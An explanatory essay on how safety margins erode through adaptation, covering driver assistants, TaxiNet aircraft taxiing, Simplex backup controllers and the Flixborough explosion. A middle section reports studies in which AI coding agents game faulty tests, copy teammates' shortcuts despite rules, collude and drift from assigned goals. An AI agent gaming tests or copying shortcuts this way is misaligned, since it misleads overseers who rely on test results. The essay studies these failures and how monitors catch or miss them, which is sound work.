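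new h = h + 0.1 × (1.8 − h − m)

new m = m + 0.1 × (2.2 − h − m)

Each rule is written as if the other side's contribution were fixed. If the assistant stayed at 0.5 seconds, the driver would settle at 1.3 and stop adapting. When both adapt, no combination lets both stop adapting, because the gap cannot be 1.8 and 2.2 seconds at once.

| Trips | Driver's contribution | Assistant's contribution | Gap |
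|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 25 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 50 | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |

The gap never changes, so measuring the gap could not reveal this drift. If a dirty sensor switches the assistant off after 50 trips, the driver's habits provide a gap of only half a second. Adams had a similar problem in the X-15, where no cockpit light showed that the reaction controls were off.

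If both sides have the same target and correct gradually, the gap settles at that target and their contributions stop changing. Large corrections can make the gap oscillate even when the targets match. Suppose both target 2 seconds, the gap is 1.5 seconds, and each corrects the whole error at once. The gap becomes 2.5 seconds, then 1.5 again, and keeps alternating.

The gap itself can shrink if the two sides rely on assumptions about each other instead of measuring the total. Suppose both want a 2-second gap, but the driver assumes the assistant provides 1.5 seconds of it and the assistant's designers assume the same of the driver. Each then provides 0.5 seconds, and the actual gap is 1 second. The F-15 pilots and AWACS crew made much the same mistake when each expected the other to check for friendly helicopters.

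Real people do not always treat a machine as fixed. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 20 people in each. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a hidden number, m, that the machine controlled. The machine was programmed to minimise a different quantity, ½m² + h² − hm.

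In the first experiment, the machine followed a simple update rule:

new m = m − α × (m − h)

The adaptation rate, α, ranged from 0 to 1. At 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 and people settled near there too. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own action alone. At 1, the machine copied the person's position almost immediately, and people moved to about 0.2, where they did better. They had discovered how the machine would respond and used that to their advantage. If people had updated by the same kind of rule as the machine, changing the machine's adaptation rate would not have changed where the two settled.

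In the second experiment, the machine made small changes to its behaviour, estimated how the person responded and chose its best response. This again left the person better off and the machine worse off. In the third, the machine set m to a multiple of h, tried slightly different multiples and kept moving toward whichever lowered its own cost. It never estimated what the person wanted. By the end, its average cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible.

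The formulas in the paper give the costs at the theoretical outcomes, which the participants approached.

| Machine's method | Person's position | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's response | 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its multiple by trial | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

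The machine's behaviour in the last row works because it changes which position is best for the person. When m is 5/11 of h, the person's cost is lowest at exactly 0, which is the machine's target for the cursor. The participants were still choosing well, given how the machine behaved.

Moving a cursor for 10 to 14 minutes is very different from driving, and no participant could come to harm. But the experiments show that a machine can influence people without any model of their goals, and that the way it learns helps determine who benefits. If a car company trained an assistant to reduce how often drivers override it, the assistant might learn to discourage overrides rather than to drive better, and drivers would then get less practice at taking over.

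The same influence could help if the machine's objective included the driver's readiness. An assistant might learn which reminders bring a driver's eyes back to the road, or leave a larger gap when the driver seems tired. To improve safety this way, the assistant needs to measure how much protection the driver is providing. It could sometimes hand back part of the task in light traffic and time the driver's response. Like the test signals in adaptive control, this would disturb normal operation, and the least attentive drivers would be most at risk during the test.

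## AI agents that copy one another's shortcuts

Drivers mostly adapt to a machine through their own experience, but people in organisations also pick up habits from colleagues. AI agents that work in teams can also pick up habits from one another. These agents are language models that write code, run tools and read one another's work. Developers often check the code with automatic tests. Agents sometimes pass these tests without solving the underlying problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

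Sumer Vaid (2026), not the Vaid who simulated the hospital models, tested whether such shortcuts spread in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six leading models, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About four-fifths of these ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the detailed results describe that model.

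### How the experiments worked

Each agent received a programming problem from the *ImpossibleBench* (2025) collection. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed and an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

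Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Control agents worked alone or saw an empty record.

Only 7 per cent of agents took a shortcut when working alone, but 33 per cent of those in teams did so in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 took a shortcut, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence. The first shortcuts therefore did not depend on having teammates.

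In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted shortcut cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from differences between the problems, since a team with no shortcuts in its first round may have had a problem that was hard to cheat on. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting shortcuts in the record.

| Model | No shortcut in the record | One accepted shortcut | Three accepted shortcuts |
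|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted shortcut, but other Claude models have readily copied shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they hacked their tests, then showed the models' code to other agents. When shown code from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the shortcut in 52 to 85 per cent of submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in under 1 per cent.

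### Acceptance, rejection and warnings

Vaid then kept the shortcut the same and changed the information about it in the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the shortcut in the record cheated.

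Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted shortcut may look like permission, and it also shows agents a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first, but agents also copied rejected code, which supports the second. Both are probably true, which would explain why rejecting a shortcut but leaving it visible gave only partial protection.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more when they came before the shortcut was accepted. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the shortcut as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference.

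Hu and colleagues found that most of the AI reviewers they tested let more shortcuts through when shown that the code had passed the default tests. Overall, the reviewers blocked most shortcuts but also rejected some genuine solutions.

### New problems and large networks

To test whether the habit carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted shortcut on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The first group may have been repeating their own behaviour, since most had probably cheated already and could still see the whole conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted shortcut, and 32 per cent if it had not.

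Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network included one agent planted to cheat in every round and 64 planted to submit honest code. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted shortcut to 30 per cent three rounds later, compared with 12 per cent at that point when the honest agents posted warnings.

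Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours after the start, so agents and their neighbours could have cheated for a shared reason. But in teams of the same size with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, which suggests that seeing the shortcut was the main cause.

The shortcut spread on only one of the two programming problems. Networks working on the other problem also had a planted cheater, but all 3,055 agents in them followed the rule. Two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical.

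### How similar is this to practical drift?

In Snook's account, local habits replace written rules. Vaid's agents all had the rule in their instructions, but most followed a teammate's example instead once it had worked. Some also cheated after seeing honesty fail. When six honest teammates had submitted code that failed the faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

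*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spread of a deviation also depends on whether it succeeds. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and colluding benefited them only if enough of them did it. Collusion grew when two or four colluders were enough, because early successes encouraged the other agents. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

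Agents face different pressures from people because they do not get tired or worry about their careers. For them, the nearest equivalent to Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients may be training that rewards agents for passing tests. Hu and colleagues also found that some AI coordinators gave more work to an agent that hacked its tests than to an honest version of the same model, a little like a manager who favours the team with the best figures without asking how it got them.

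The spread is also much faster than practical drift, which builds up over many uneventful days. Vaid measured it in rounds, which probably took minutes each because an agent could use its tools at most 20 times per round. Cheating here could jump from 9 to 86 per cent after a single example.

### Does copying from a prompt count as learning?

Vaid's agents responded to text in their prompts without changing their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, but disagree about how much learning it involves. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concludes that the model mainly identifies which task it faces, using skills it already has. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalises poorly to unfamiliar tasks. *Learning without training* (Dherin,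 Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that text in the prompt can have the same effect on a model's output as a temporary change to its parameters, even though the parameters stay the same.

Where the change is stored and how long it lasts matter more for drift. In Vaid's experiments, most of the effect disappeared when a new agent received only notes, so the change was stored mainly in the conversation and the shared record. Practical drift in an organisation can also outlast the people who began it, because newcomers learn from the current staff.

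A group of agents can keep a habit even if none of them has a memory. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between A and B. The choices closely fitted this formula:

probability of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference for A. Suppose β is 2 and only 10 per cent of agents support A, so m is −0.8. If h is 0.1, the next agent chooses A about 6 per cent of the time, so support for A shrinks further despite the model's preference. If h is 0.4, the next agent chooses A about 17 per cent of the time, and support for A recovers.

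De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding agents that never changed their opinions. On one disputed social question, 35 of them shifted a group of 50, and the group did not shift back after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 could not produce a lasting change. The agents were stating opinions rather than taking actions, but the first result shows how a deviation could persist without any change to the models' parameters.

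### Did the tasks have a safety margin?

Vaid's tasks had no graded safety margin. An agent either passed the faulty test or did not, and passing it harmed nobody. The results therefore show how rule-breaking spreads, but not whether a system moves gradually toward a safety boundary.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. An agent's drift score rose from 0 to 1 as it put more money into investments that went against its orders. Most recent models stayed near 0 for 30 steps, but when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. The score measures how far an agent moved from its assigned goal, not how close it came to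 danger.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to measuring a shrinking margin. Agents could solve maths problems directly or pay more to use a coding tool, which easy problems rarely needed and hard ones often did. After training that encouraged tool use, one model used the tool on 57 per cent of hard problems if it had seen no easy ones first. After five easy problems, it used the tool on 17 per cent of hard ones, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

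Like people in Snook's applied state, the model had dropped a step that ordinary work did not require. Its performance on easy problems hardly changed, so an operator who saw only those would not have noticed that the step was missing. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, and it was responding to the history of successes in its prompt.

### Would it last outside the laboratory?

Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents to see whether shortcuts survived after the agent that introduced them left. With a full range of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the shortcuts. On hard tasks, the shortcuts persisted in several chains and became more common in one. Comments in the code that justified the shortcut also became more frequent and more persuasive.

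While a shortcut is still rare, their model gives its share of passing submissions at the next step as:

next share = R × present share, where R = kθ ÷ u

Suppose each agent sees k examples, copies the shortcut with probability θ when exactly one example contains it, and passes honestly with probability u when none does. The shortcut spreads if R = kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying, it dies out if agents can solve 80 per cent of tasks honestly (R is about 0.63) and spreads if they can solve only 30 per cent (R is about 1.67).

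Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no honest solution can pass, so honest work is never labeled "accepted". Most real tasks probably have honest solutions, which should slow the spread of shortcuts. But agents are most likely to need a shortcut on hard tasks, where honest solutions are scarce.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, give another reason to expect limited spread. They designed ideas that agents would pass on and save in their memory files. Some ideas spread, but harmful ones spread less easily, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions almost completely stopped infection. Evidence from real deployments is still sparse. In a recent security incident, some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. However, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these agents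 may have been misbehaving before they met.

If developers train later models on accepted work, a shortcut could also become part of those models' parameters and remain there after the shared record is gone. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

### Drift at the companies that build AI

The drift that Barkett and colleagues describe at AI companies happens among people, over years of decisions about testing and release. They identify four mechanisms of drift in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

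| Mechanism | Past example | Claimed equivalent at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe | Staff who want a delay must argue against the race to release |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Information about reactor faults did not reach people who could act on it | Safety teams' findings may not affect release decisions |
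| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. The documentation helps explain how each mechanism works, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how often the mechanism leads to disaster. The cases can also be interpreted in more than one way. Perrow and Hopkins disagreed about Three Mile Island, and Barkett and colleagues add a third explanation, the operators' habit of improvising around faults.

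They concede that their observations of AI companies are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that AI developers pay more attention to these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Vaid could run the same team again with one label changed, but nobody can test how a looser schedule would have affected the Challenger launch.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that researchers could run before a disaster happens. They could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and compare the dates with outside events. The changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, whereas the rules should loosen after competitors' moves if companies are normalising deviance. These explanations may be hard to separate, because a rival's new model can bring both competitive pressure and new evidence about risk.

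## Autonomous aircraft taxiing: measuring a shrinking safety margin

Engineers can measure a taxiing aircraft's safety margin as the distance from its wheels to the runway's edge. Pilots normally steer by a painted centreline. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, follows the line with a neural network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line (cross-track error) and its angle to the line (heading error). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement, that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

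Automated taxiing is still experimental. Boeing (2025) describes trials at a NASA site in California in which a small Cessna taxied while its pilots kept their hands mostly off the controls. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the trials were part of a project with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, to work out requirements for safety-related AI.

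In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use a similar system to show how engineers might detect practical drift before an accident. Their figures are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet.

### How the margin shrinks

In the example, an aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. Dirt or water may hide the centreline, or the controller may malfunction and steer away from it. Either can cause the aircraft to exceed its permitted cross-track error and then run off the side of the runway (a lateral overrun).

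Five barriers reduce this risk. Runtime monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy and perception failover act before the aircraft exceeds its tracking limit. Perception failover disengages the neural network once the aircraft deviates by a set distance or for a set time. The fifth barrier, emergency braking, acts after the aircraft exceeds the limit.

If an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, operators could widen the tracking limit or let the network steer for longer before failover disengages it. Either change may be reasonable on a wide, dry runway in clear weather, but both reduce the safety margin. An aircraft's sideways speed is its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading error. At 25 knots (12.9 metres a second), an aircraft with a heading error of 5 degrees moves 1.1 metres sideways for each second that failover is delayed.

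The safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to operate, had ruled out these larger deviations. But on almost every run the aircraft has metres to spare, and the only visible effect of the deviations is a shorter taxi time. After enough uneventful runs, staff stop seeing them as violations.

### From barriers to a risk ratio

Denney and Pai turn the claims in the safety case into indicators. Each indicator combines a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which the metric is measured. One indicator for the whole system sets a limit of one lateral overrun in a million taxi runs. Indicators for the barriers need much less exposure because barriers fail more often than aircraft leave the runway.

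In the example, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, giving an estimated reliability of 75 per cent. Denney and Pai set a stricter threshold, one standard deviation above this estimate, which allows at most 2 failures in 10 runs. After deployment, operators let the network disengage later, and staff count 4 failures in 10 runs. Staff must keep using the original definition of a failure, because a looser one would hide the effect of disengaging later.

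Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, so estimated reliability falls to 71 per cent. The same runs raise the estimated chance of hidden markings from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Denney and Pai put both estimates into a model of all the barriers, then divide the resulting risk by the approved level to get the risk ratio.

| Situation | Estimated overruns per million runs | Risk ratio |
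|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 16 | 1 |
| Later disengagement | 24 | 1.5 |
| Wider tracking limit and later braking as well | 240 | 15 |

The second row still falls in the "low" risk category, so staff who looked only at the category would see no change. The third row exceeds the approved risk even if no aircraft has ever left the runway. Most of that jump comes from the brakes, whose reliability is now 96 per cent. The figures imply that it was previously about 99.6 per cent. This drop of about 3.6 percentage points makes brake failure ten times as likely.

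The method is good at showing where risk has grown, but ten runs are too few to support these conclusions. If failover still worked exactly 75 per cent of the time, the chance of 4 or more failures in 10 runs would be about 22 per cent. At that success rate, the threshold of 2 failures would give a false alarm in 47 per cent of ten-run periods. Denney and Pai plan to carry this uncertainty through the risk model, which currently uses single estimates.

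The risk ratio of 1.5 is also weaker evidence about the relaxed barrier than it seems, because the new estimate for hidden markings alone would raise the risk by roughly 31 per cent, and the weaker failover alone by about 13 per cent. The count of successes is questionable too, because it includes every run without a failed disengagement, even if the aircraft never needed failover. If hidden markings occurred only four times, as the update assumes, failover failed every time, and its estimated reliability should fall to 67 per cent. Denney and Pai also assume that the baseline of 16 overruns per million is acceptable, although it is above the one-in-a-million target they use to illustrate indicators.

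Their last step is to keep the indicators consistent with the safety case. Its argument traces each accident back to its causes and includes claims that each barrier works and that each cause has a stated probability. Some of the reasoning may not be measurable, but every measurable claim needs an indicator, and every indicator needs a matching claim. If operators relax the brakes, staff can use these matches to find the claim that is no longer true. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes growing awareness that static safety arguments can go out of date as operating conditions change.

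Consistency between claims and indicators is a weaker safeguard when the controller learns. An update could create a new way to fail that no claim covers, and the claims and indicators would still match.

### Why counting accidents is too slow

If every run has the same probability p of an overrun, the chance of no overruns in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, this chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3 million runs, so an operator needs about that many runs without an overrun to support a rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. If one overrun occurs, the operator needs about 4.7 million runs.

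Detecting a change is also slow. Suppose the true rate rises from 16 to 24 overruns per million runs, as in the second row of the table. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, staff would need about 1.8 million runs, which would include about 44 overruns.

Barrier failures provide evidence sooner. The example's figures imply that about 6 runs in 1,000 exceed the tracking limit after the first change, so the brakes would be needed in 100 real emergencies over about 17,000 runs.

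All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but a controller that updates every month may never complete 3 million runs with one set of parameters. Combining results from before and after an update can also obscure a drop in reliability. Suppose failover works in 750 of its first 1,000 runs in service, and then an update cuts its reliability to 50 per cent. After another 100 runs, the combined estimate would still be about 73 per cent, and it would fall even more slowly if the earlier record were longer.

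In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose a rule that reacts faster. They distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones that give earlier warning. Their example is a driving system that detects traffic cones. A monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the system missed at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence grows gradually without violations, but any violation reduces it immediately.

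They tested the rule in a simulator, which gave the monitor the position of every cone. An aircraft would need an independent measurement of its position to count the network's errors in the same way. The thresholds may also need extensive tuning.

### A baseline that moves

Monitoring systems often compare a measurement with its recent average, which helps them cope with seasonal changes but can completely hide slow erosion. For example, if the safety margin shrinks by 2 per cent a month, it stays about 4 per cent below the average of the previous three months, so an alarm set to sound at 10 per cent below that average never sounds.

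| Month | Share of original margin left | Fall below previous three months' average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 4% |
| 12 | 78% | 4% |
| 24 | 62% | 4% |

If the margin shrinks by 2 per cent a month, 38 per cent of it is gone in two years without the alarm sounding. Even a loss of 5 per cent a month would stay just under the alarm threshold, and it would remove 71 per cent of the margin over the same period. An alarm set at 10 per cent below the original margin would sound in the sixth month at the 2 per cent rate. Denney and Pai's risk ratio has the same advantage, because it always compares the present risk with the approved baseline. They suggest fitting a line to successive risk ratios to show how fast the risk is changing.

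A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, also uses a fixed reference. It adds up small shortfalls that would not trigger an alarm by themselves:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + shortfall − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Suppose the shortfall is measured as a percentage of the original margin, the allowance is 2, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 20. If the margin shrinks by 2 per cent a month, the totals for the first six months are 0, 2, 6, 12, 19 and 29, so the alarm sounds in the sixth month.

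The simple 10 per cent alarm is as fast as the CUSUM alarm here, but it gives more false alarms. If measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 per cent and the margin is not shrinking, the simple alarm sounds about once in 13 years and the CUSUM alarm about once in 78 years.

Both methods fail if staff keep changing the reference. A team might restart the chart after each monthly update because the old data describe an earlier version of the controller. The shortfall would then never exceed the allowance, and the CUSUM total would stay at zero. Staff should collect new evidence for each new version but still compare that version with the margin originally approved.

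### What other detectors can miss

Data-drift detectors compare a network's recent inputs with its training data. A detector might react to the first snow of winter, but a looser tracking limit hardly changes the camera's images. If the network retrains on its own runs, images taken several metres from the centreline can become part of the reference data, and the detector would then treat them as normal.

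Controller-performance indices measure how well a controller suppresses variation. A common one divides the lowest variance any controller could achieve by the measured variance. A steady controller scores well even if it follows the wrong line. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) reports that a simulated taxiing system often followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. An index calculated from the neural network's position estimates could still have been high. The paper's models instead forecast safety measures, including the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. Those forecasts may become unreliable if the controller later learns to behave differently.

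Periodic test disturbances provide the excitation that smooth taxiing lacks. Engineers could steer the aircraft half a metre off the centreline and time its return, but this would not show how it recovers from a 3-metre deviation. A controller that learns from the tests might also improve only at the tested manoeuvre. The tests would then make the safety margin look larger than it is.

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so successive measurements become more alike and their variance grows. Both changes can serve as early-warning signals. The variance is 1.3 times that of the underlying disturbances if half of each deviation carries over to the next measurement, and 5.3 times if nine-tenths carries over.

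The edge of a runway is not a tipping point of this kind, because an aircraft can follow a line one metre from the edge with perfect stability. A controller losing stability may also produce different signals. In the two-parameter loop described earlier, deviations changed sign at every step as the controller approached instability, so successive measurements became less alike. A learning controller could also hide the warning by smoothing small fluctuations while moving closer to the edge.

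The most useful single measurement for taxiing is probably the aircraft's distance to the runway edge, taken with a sensor the neural network does not use and plotted against the approved margin.

### A fixed envelope with a backup controller

Engineers can also limit how far drift goes without detecting it first. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks a high-performance but not fully verified controller and switches to a simpler, verified backup when the system approaches a safety limit. Engineers originally proposed this design for safely testing new controllers and updating control software, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), so it suits a controller that keeps changing.

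A simple envelope for taxiing might be:

(cross-track error ÷ 5 metres)² + (heading error ÷ 20 degrees)² ≤ 1

Suppose the backup takes over when the left-hand side reaches 0.65. An aircraft 3 metres off line with a heading error of 5 degrees gives a value of 0.42, so the neural network stays in control. At 4 metres with the same heading error, the value is 0.70 and the backup takes over. The gap between 0.65 and 1 gives the backup room to recover. The switching rule stays the same however much the network's parameters change.

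*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with controllers that kept learning. In one simulation, a cart had to balance a pole under friction outside the range used in training. The cart and pole never left the safety envelope with the backup, but they did leave it without the backup, whether or not the controller kept learning. The backup also replaced unsafe actions in the controller's training data with safe ones. In a test on a real four-legged robot, the backup held control for ten steps at a time, then returned it to the learning controller.

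The safety guarantee assumes a limit on how far the backup's model can differ from the real system. Ice or a damaged tyre could push the difference past that limit. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. This lets engineers use backups that are difficult to verify beforehand, but the checks have to finish in time.

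The envelope is also hard to size. To be safe, it must exclude states from which the backup cannot recover, but if it is too small, the backup keeps interrupting a controller that was doing well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate safe regions in advance and combine them during operation to suit current conditions. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that followed a path using the same two errors as the taxiing aircraft. Choosing a controller took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10 per cent of the time available.

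Jäger and colleagues also explain why they did not use two gentler methods. Safety filters adjust individual commands, but they can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary and wear out equipment. Blending gives the backup controller more influence gradually, but the two controllers' commands may cancel out.

Stopping is not always safe for an aircraft. Slides from Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) list two requirements for automated taxiing: keeping the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimising unnecessary stops on the runway. The second requirement gives operators a good reason to widen an envelope that causes too many stops. Whether an envelope stays fixed therefore depends on people, who are also subject to Rasmussen's cost gradient.

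The monitor also needs to know where the aircraft is. If it uses the same camera and network as the controller, an aircraft following an imaginary line 5 metres from the centreline would appear on course. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant information to it. It adds that thresholds set by testing provide evidence, not formal guarantees.

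*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) accounts for some perception errors by replacing the single position estimate with a set of possible positions that should include the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if the action is acceptable for every position in the set. That probability depends on the calibration data resembling real operation, so engineers would have to recalibrate after retraining the network.

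Even a perfect envelope allows drift inside it, as the limit checks on Google's cooling system do. With no heading error, the aircraft's usual distance from the centreline could grow from 1 metre to 4 metres without the score reaching 0.65. Engineers should therefore record the score on every run and count how often the backup takes over.

Aviation regulators are cautious about controllers that learn in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for separate safety methods for each. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its current proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would have to retrain models offline, introduce updates through a controlled process and monitor them in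 service. This would prevent a controller from drifting between updates, but the safety margin could still shrink by, say, 2 per cent with each approved version if reviewers compare each version only with the one before.

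## The Flixborough explosion and the review of plant changes

Chemical companies also review each plant change before making it, a practice called management of change. They adopted it partly because of an explosion at Flixborough in eastern England on 1 June 1974. The plant was using a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed, and the pipe broke.

### The bypass

The plant belonged to Nypro and made an ingredient of nylon. Cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row, each set a little lower than the one before. It was under pressure at 155°C, so a large leak would quickly form a cloud of vapour. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the official inquiry's report, reports that staff found the fifth reactor leaking on the evening of 27 March. Its steel shell had a crack about six feet long.

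The next morning, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. Only one of them was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other reactors. The inquiry did not think that anyone had knowingly taken a risk, but it blamed their oversights on the wish to resume production. Rasmussen later cited Flixborough as an example of migration.

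The pipe looked like a routine plumbing job, and nobody at the meeting noticed that its two ends would be at different heights. The works engineer had left early that year, the company had not found a successor, and nobody else on site was qualified to handle an unfamiliar mechanical engineering problem. Nobody consulted an outside engineer who was available to give advice, and who later testified that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors.

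Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the pressure. The pipe they built had two bends, with a flexible bellows at each end. The pressure pushed on each end with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the ends were out of line, these forces tended to turn the assembly and pushed sideways on the bellows with a force of nearly 3 tonnes, and bellows are not made to take any sideways force. Nobody calculated these forces or consulted the manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement unless the pipe had adequate support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched a proper support, but nobody built it, and the pipe rested on scaffold poles.

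Before restarting on 1 April, staff filled the system with nitrogen to look for leaks, but they did not test the pipe's strength. A proper strength test would have exceeded the safety valves' opening pressure and would almost certainly have broken the assembly before it held any cyclohexane.

| Pressure (kg/cm²) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure |
| 9.0 | Highest pressure in the leak test |
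| 9.1–9.3 | Low probability that the bypass would break at working temperature |
| 9.7–9.9 | Even chance that it would break |
| 11 | Safety valves open |

The bypass worked without trouble for two months. Staff then shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere and began restarting it on 1 June. During restarts, operators sometimes let the pressure reach about 9.2 before venting the excess, which had been harmless in the original plant. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator, adds that a shortage of nitrogen would have discouraged venting that day. The pressure probably rose to about that level again, this time with the reactors hotter. The pipe folded and tore away, leaving two 28-inch holes, and the escaping vapour exploded soon after. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged about 1,800 houses.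 It happened on a Saturday, when far fewer people than usual were at work.

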